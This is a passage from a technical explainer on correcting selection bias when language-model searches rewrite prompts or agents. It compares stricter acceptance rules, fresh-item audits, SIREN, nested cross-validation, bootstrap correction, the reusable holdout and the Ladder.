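These results support asking for more evidence before accepting a change. They don't favour betting tests in particular, because a simpler paired test with a fixed number of questions did about equally well. Caution also reduced the gain when ZayxShawn made the starting instruction less harmful. The usual rule then gained 18 points and PACE only 14, even though 17 per cent of the changes that the usual rule accepted were false.

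### Better decisions, but not better runs

Hu and Tang asked whether stricter rules for accepting rewrites lead to better instructions by the end of a run. In their main study, they compared three stricter rules with keeping any rewrite that scored better. The first required an improvement that was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The second chose the best rewrite on half of the selection items and confirmed it on the other half. The third was a Bayesian rule that used a pilot run to estimate how good rewrites usually are.

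None of the three alternative rules beat the simple rule. With 16 selection items, the Bayesian rule finished 2.1 points lower than the simple rule on held-out items, averaged over 32 pairs of runs, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.3 points lower to 0.1 higher. The confirmation rule finished 1.6 points lower, a difference that could easily be chance. The significance test accepted only three changes in 32 runs. As a result, on TREC, the question-sorting task, the smaller model missed out on 7.4 points of real improvement and the larger one on 12.3.

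Yet stricter rules did lead to better individual decisions. Hu and Tang replayed recorded decisions with 16 fresh items for each. The simple rule lowered held-out accuracy by an average of 0.47 points per decision, while the Bayesian rule raised it by 0.28, mostly because it accepted changes in 8 per cent of decisions instead of 44. About 59 per cent of the changes it accepted were still harmful, nearly the same share as under the simple rule. PACE raised accuracy by only 0.02 points per decision, because 16 items rarely produce the eight or more net wins it requires.

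The right amount of caution depends on how good the proposals are. If their true effects have an average of $\mu$ and a standard deviation of $s$, and each measured gain has an independent error with a standard deviation of $e$, the best rule for a single decision is to accept the top rewrite when

$$\text{measured gain} > -\mu\,\frac{e^2}{s^2}$$

In the pilot for the larger model on TREC, the first rewrites improved accuracy by 4.9 points on average, while later ones lowered it by 7.2, with a standard deviation of 7.2. If the measurement variance is 0.1 per item, which is within the range Hu and Tang observed, the loop should accept a later rewrite only if its measured gain is at least about 8.7 points on 16 items, or about 0.5 points on 256. For the first rewrites, the formula gives a negative threshold, so the loop should accept even a small measured loss. A 5 per cent significance test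 would require a gain of about 13 points on 16 items for both first and later rewrites, so it would reject many of the valuable early changes.

The formula covers one decision on fresh items, but the loops reused their items, so lock-in may have made the simple rule stricter than it looks. A small experiment that fits this explanation drew new selection items for every generation. The simple rule then accepted 33 changes in three runs instead of 16, and the final held-out gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. The experiment covered only one task and model, and the loops with new items also had fewer valid rewrites to choose from.

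Hu and Tang's results are compatible with ZayxShawn's, because the two studies gave the agents different opportunities to improve. PACE did best when nearly every change was useless. In Hu and Tang's exploratory runs with their smallest model and 16 items, a related betting test never accepted a change. It therefore avoided the simple rule's 5.4-point loss on Banking77, the bank-message task, but missed a 15.8-point gain on TREC. With 64 items, the betting test gained 16.0 points on TREC, close to the simple rule's 17.8, and still avoided a loss on Banking77. These results come from only three runs in each case, but they suggest that adding selection items can greatly reduce the gains a cautious test misses.

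Stricter acceptance rules did not make the selection scores reliable either. In the main study with 16 items, the final instructions chosen by the confirmation and Bayesian rules still scored 10 to 22 points higher on the selection items than on held-out ones.

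## How can the winner's score be reported without the selection bias?

Even if a search picks its winner using inflated scores, the winner's gain can be measured accurately on items the search never used. The simplest way is to score both the starting system and the winner on those items. Neither was chosen for its luck on them, so luck is as likely to lower the measured gain as to raise it.

### How many fresh items does an audit need?

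Hu and Tang tried this on their loops, in which language models rewrote their own instructions. They repeatedly split 600 held-out items in half, treated the gain on one half as the true gain, and drew a small audit set from the other half. The table gives the average error (bias) and typical error (root mean square) of each way of reporting the gain, in percentage points.

| Source of the reported gain | Bias, loops with 16 selection items | Typical error | Bias, loops with 256 selection items | Typical error |
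|---|---|---|---|---|
| The loop's own selection score | +10.8 | 15.5 | +1.8 | 4.7 |
| Selection score, shrunk to allow for luck | +0.7 | 10.7 | −1.4 | 5.3 |
| 16 fresh items | 0.0 | 10.7 | +0.1 | 12.3 |
| 64 fresh items | 0.0 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 6.7 |
| 128 fresh items | −0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 5.1 |

An audit with 64 items takes 128 scorings, a tenth of what a loop with 16 selection items uses on its candidates. It removes the average bias, but a single estimate is still typically off by about 6 points, roughly the average true gain of those loops (6.2 points). For loops with 256 selection items, the same audit was less accurate than the loop's own score, which was slightly biased but based on four times as many items. A very small audit is therefore better than the selection score only if that score is badly inflated.

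The shrinkage method needs no extra scoring. It multiplies each accepted candidate's lead over its generation by an estimate of how much of that lead is real. This worked on average but not in individual cases. In loops that used 16 selection items and accepted any improvement, the remaining bias ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points, depending on the task and model.

To reach a 95 per cent interval of plus or minus $h$, an audit needs

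$$n = v\left(\frac{1.96}{h}\right)^2$$

items, where $v$ is the variance per item of the difference between the two systems' scores. If the systems disagree on a share $q$ of the items and the gain is $\Delta$, then $v = q - \Delta^2$. Two systems that disagree on a tenth of the items and have a small gain between them have a variance of about 0.1. An interval of plus or minus 2 points then takes $0.1 \times 98^2$, or about 960 items, while plus or minus 4 points takes 240.

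The variance can be higher when the search has changed the system a lot. For Hu and Tang's first and last instructions, the errors in the table imply a variance of about 0.17, which would raise the number of items needed from 960 to about 1,600. That is still far fewer than the roughly 4,800 items each system would need if the two were scored on separate items, assuming 50 per cent accuracy.

Few agent benchmarks have 960 tasks to spare, but checking a large gain takes less precision. The Darwin Gödel Machine's search left 300 SWE-bench tasks unused. Testing the winner on them would have given an interval of about plus or minus 5 points at best, enough to check a reported gain of 30 points. Traders are worse off because they can't write more test questions and must wait for new returns. Measuring a Sharpe ratio to within plus or minus 0.5 takes about 15 years of them.

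The fresh items must also be new in content. Hu and Tang found that 12 questions in one held-out set also appeared word for word among the items available to the search, although removing them did not change the main results. The developer also has to report the audit result whatever it is, because searching further after a disappointing result would turn the audit items into selection data.

### SIREN: what is the search itself worth?

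An audit measures one winner. A developer who plans to reuse the method that produced it, or compare that method with another, might instead want to know how well the method can be expected to perform. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the expected score on fresh tasks of the whole "tune-then-deploy" procedure. This is the average score over all possible outcomes of running the search with a given budget on a random development sample and deploying whatever it returns.

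Their method, SIREN, starts once the search has finished:

1. Freeze a shortlist of the search's best candidates. The main experiments kept six or ten.
2. Score each of them on a separate pool of items that the search did not use.
3. Split the pool at random into two halves.
4. On the first half, calculate each candidate's average score $s_k$ and turn it into a weight, $w_k = e^{s_k/\tau} / \sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}$. Higher scores get higher weights, and a smaller $\tau$ makes the differences larger.
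5. On the second half, calculate each candidate's average score $t_k$. The result for this split is $\sum_k w_k t_k$.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, ten times in the main experiments, and average the results.
7. For the confidence interval, work out how much each item contributed to the final figure, both by shifting the weights and by shifting the scores. Multiply these contributions by random numbers from a bell curve, add them up, and repeat 2,000 times. The spread of the totals shows how much the estimate would vary with a different pool.

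SIREN's splitting resembles CSCV, but the pool played no part in building the candidates. SIREN therefore avoids the flaw that gave the hill-climb a PBO of zero on pure noise. CSCV would avoid it too if run on a pool like this.

Step 4 replaces a firm choice with a weighted one because the theory requires it. If two candidates are nearly tied, a single item can change the winner, and the usual formulas for uncertainty fail. In a simulation with two candidates, 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value in as few as 89.8 per cent of trials with a firm choice, and in at least 93.7 per cent with a weighted one. The theory also assumes that the items are independent draws from one population and that the shortlist stays fixed.

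The weighting changes what SIREN measures, though. Zhang and colleagues set $\tau$ to 1 in their main experiments. If three candidates have accuracies of 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40, this setting gives them weights of 0.32, 0.33 and 0.35 and produces an estimate of 0.352, which is almost the plain average of the shortlist. A developer would deploy the third candidate, which has an accuracy of 0.40. Setting $\tau$ to 0.01 would bring the estimate close to 0.40 but would also bring back most of the instability of choosing a single candidate.

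### Did it change any decisions?

Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark. They tuned prompts for eleven open-weight models using two search methods (random search and the prompt-optimisation toolkit DSPy) and four budgets, giving 176 combinations across the two subjects. For each combination, they tested whether the tuned system beat the default prompt, and compared the result with a reference value calculated by applying SIREN's own weighted rule to 100,000 random splits.

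| Questions and search method | Winner's plain score minus reference | Correct verdicts from the winner's score | Correct verdicts from SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.1 points | 21 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.4 | 33 of 44 | 43 of 44 |
| Law, random search | +1.9 | 15 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.0 | 40 of 44 | 40 of 44 |

In total, the winner's score matched the reference verdict in 109 cases, and SIREN matched it in 167. By this standard, SIREN would have changed many deployment decisions. But the standard favours SIREN, because the reference is close to the shortlist's average and the best candidate should beat that average. For example, one DSPy search for the model Yi-1.5 on mathematics produced a best prompt that scored 21.4 per cent, against 19.6 for the default. SIREN's estimate was 19.3, which suggests keeping the default. A developer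 who can deploy the best prompt has little reason to care that the shortlist as a whole did not improve on the default.

The researchers acknowledge this and also judged each method by the rule it was meant to describe. By that test, the winner's plain score and SIREN each gave 165 correct verdicts, with average errors of 0.22 and 0.24 points respectively. So most of the changed verdicts came from evaluating a different rule, not from removing luck.

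This second comparison, however, understates how inflated the winner's score is. It draws new samples from the recorded results but takes each chosen prompt's average over all the recorded items as its true score. The winner looked best on those same items, so any luck in that average counts as merit. A simulation with known true scores is a better guide. With 50 equally good candidates and 500 items, the winner's score was 4.3 points too high, and its 95 per cent interval contained the true score only 49 per cent of the time. Intervals based on SIREN contained it 94 to 95 per cent of the time.

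SIREN's guarantee also covers only one finished search and its shortlist. The original goal was to estimate the expected score of the whole procedure, which depends on how much searches vary. To check the difference, Zhang and colleagues reran one search on five development samples with two random seeds each. SIREN had estimated 35.0 per cent from a single run, and the prompts returned by the ten runs averaged 35.2 per cent. However, the interval for the difference between the single run's weighted rule and the average returned prompt ran from −3.0 to +1.9 points, so the two could still differ by more than the researchers' 1-point margin.

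### Nested selection: rerunning the whole search

*Nested selection*, known in machine learning as nested cross-validation, measures the procedure more directly. The researcher divides the data into, say, five parts, runs the entire search on four of them, and scores the winner once on the fifth. After doing this with each part held out in turn, the researcher averages the five scores. The researcher then runs the search once more on all the data to produce the system for actual use.

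This separation holds for any search method, because each search builds its candidates without the part of the data used to test them. If the hill-climb were rerun this way on pure noise, its average test profit would be zero, which is correct.

The drawback of nested cross-validation is the number of models it has to train. *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation* (Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues, 2017) puts this number on the order of $K^2C$ for $K$ parts and $C$ settings, because each held-out part requires a separate cross-validation to choose the settings. With ten parts and 100 settings, that is about 9,000 models, compared with 1,000 for ordinary cross-validation.

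An evolutionary search with a fixed scoring set doesn't have the inner loop, but it still requires a complete run for each part. These runs take little computing for Gençay's trading agent, but for the research agents that Srikanth and colleagues improved over eight days, five reruns would take another 40 days. A developer could shorten each rerun, but would then measure a weaker search.

Nested selection also gives little information about the system the developer ends up with. The five searches return five different winners, and the final search returns a sixth. If runs vary a lot, as searches led by language models often do, the sixth may be much better or worse than the average of the first five. When data are plentiful, running one search and testing its winner on an untouched test set takes less compute and measures the system the developer will actually use. Nested selection is most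 useful when data are scarce, because it eventually uses every item for testing.

Zhang and colleagues compared it with SIREN for one model on the law questions, using five parts and four random seeds, which required 20 complete reruns. SIREN's average estimate was 32.7 per cent, while the same weighted rule scored 32.0 per cent on the parts set aside and the prompts that the searches returned scored 32.4 per cent. These figures agree well, but the search took little compute and chose from a fixed list of prompts, so the comparison doesn't show how SIREN would compare on a search that writes new code.

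### Resampling the predictions instead

Tsamardinos and colleagues avoid the reruns by resampling the results of a single search. Ordinary cross-validation already gives, for every setting, a prediction for each example from a model that did not train on that example. They put these predictions in a table with a row for each example and a column for each setting, and then repeat three steps a few hundred times:

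1. Draw as many rows as the table has, at random and with repeats allowed.
2. Find the setting that does best on the drawn rows.
3. Score that setting on the rows that were not drawn.

The average of the scores from step 3 is the corrected estimate. With 1,000 examples, each draw chooses a winner using about 632 different examples and scores it on the remaining 368 or so. This requires no new models. The researchers report that the correction had a bias similar to that of nested cross-validation. The correction matters most for small data sets. In earlier tests they cite, the winner's uncorrected score was often 5 to 10 per cent too high on a common classification measure when the data set had fewer than 100 examples.

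*Confidence Interval Estimation of Predictive Performance in the Context of AutoML* (2024) describes a faster version that resamples whole folds, the groups of examples that cross-validation holds out together. With ten folds, a table of 1,000 rows shrinks to ten rows.

The method closely resembles CSCV, but it draws single examples instead of blocks of time and records the winner's score instead of its rank. The score is more useful because a developer usually wants to know the expected accuracy more than the probability of falling below the median.

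The bootstrap correction has the same weakness as CSCV because it holds the candidates fixed. If a researcher lists 100 settings in advance, choosing among them is the only step that could overfit the held-out predictions, and the bootstrap repeats that step. But it would pass the hill-climb's final candidate, just as CSCV did. The correction is therefore suited to grids and random searches. It is probably tolerable for optimisers that adjust a handful of numerical settings, but it shouldn't be trusted for evolved prompts or programs.

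### Can one held-out set answer many questions?

Audits and nested selection use each test item once per search, but developers often want to check progress on held-out data throughout a long run. Each check leaks a little information about those data. The *reusable holdout*, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published in 2015, reveals as little as possible each time.

The method uses an open dataset, which the search can use freely, and a held-out dataset, which the search can query only through a program. For each candidate, the program compares the scores on the two sets. If they differ by less than a threshold, it returns the open score, which gives the search almost no new information. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. The program also adds a little noise to the threshold, so that the search can't work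 out the exact held-out score by probing the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 3 points. If a candidate scores 80 on the open data and 79 on the held-out data, the answer is 80. If it scores 88 on the open data and 78 on the held-out data, the answer is near 78, perhaps 78.6, and the question uses up one unit of the budget. If the held-out set is large enough, all the answers are probably close to the true scores, even though later questions depend on earlier answers. For a fixed budget, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of held-out items.

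The method gives less precise answers and allows the search to overfit only a limited number of times. In Hu and Tang's loops with 16 selection items, later candidates would repeatedly exceed a 3-point threshold and soon reach that limit. The method is better suited to a search that overfits only occasionally.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, promise less and need no second data set. They designed their method for public competitions such as Kaggle's. The Ladder keeps track only of the best result so far. It releases a new score only if an entry beats that result by more than a set step, and it rounds the score to a multiple of the step. Otherwise it repeats the old one. With a step of 1 percentage point, five entries might go like this:

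| Entry | Error on held-out data | Error released |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.2% | 30% |
| 2 | 29.4% | 30% |
| 3 | 28.7% | 29% |
| 4 | 31.5% | 29% |
| 5 | 27.8% | 28% |

The second entry is better than the first, but its error is not below 29 per cent, so the contestant learns only that the entry did not improve by a full step. A search that accumulates tiny lucky gains therefore gets no feedback to guide it.

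The proof resembles the one behind the bound for the coding agents that received one bit of feedback. An error rate can fall by a full step only so many times before it reaches zero, which limits the number of histories the contestant could see. For $k$ entries and $n$ held-out items, the released best score is within about $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$ of the true best, ignoring constants. If contestants see every score, the possible error instead grows with $\sqrt{k}$. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$, even for entries fixed in advance.

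The guarantee is weak for data sets of ordinary size. For 100 entries and 5,000 items, the formula with the best choice of step guarantees, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the released error is within about 19 percentage points of the true error. Narrowing this to about 3 points takes a million items, whereas 5,000 are enough if the 100 entries are fixed in advance.

That is a worst case, and the Ladder did much better in tests. When Blum and Hardt attacked it with entries designed to exploit the feedback, its scores picked up only a small bias, while the ordinary leaderboard's scores quickly became unreliable. On real entries from a Kaggle competition, the two leaderboards were almost the same because little overfitting had occurred. These tests used a version of the Ladder that sets its own step by checking whether an improvement is statistically significant.

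Contestants can weaken the protection by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts and to the inverse cube of the permitted error, so ten accounts need ten times as many items, and halving the error needs eight times as many. A group of agents that each had their own ladder and shared what they learned would create the same problem.

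An evolutionary search would also be hard to run on the Ladder alone. The search has to pick which of its weaker candidates to develop, and the Ladder returns the same result for all of them. The developer would still need ordinary selection data for the search and could use the Ladder as an outside check on the best candidates.

### The methods compared

None of these methods can detect a flaw that the test items share with the selection data, such as a leak or a grading error, so the last column lists other errors.

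| Method | What it estimates | What it needs | Which error it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh-item audit | The gain of one final system over its starting point | Unused items, about 960 for plus or minus 2 points at a variance of 0.1 | Luck that enters if the developer repeats the audit until it looks good |
| SIREN | The expected score of a weighted pick from a shortlist | A frozen shortlist and separate items on which to score all of it | Variation between searches, and the gap between the weighted pick and the best candidate |
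| Nested selection | The average score of the winners that a search produces | Several complete reruns of the search | How far the system actually deployed differs from that average |
| Bootstrap correction | The expected score of the best from a fixed list | Every candidate's prediction for every example | Overfitting that happens while a guided search builds its candidates |
| Reusable holdout | The approximate score of each candidate the search asks about | Open data, a large held-out set and a limit on overfitted queries | Overfitting smaller than the threshold |
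| The Ladder | The best score so far | A large held-out set and control over who can submit | Improvements smaller than the step |
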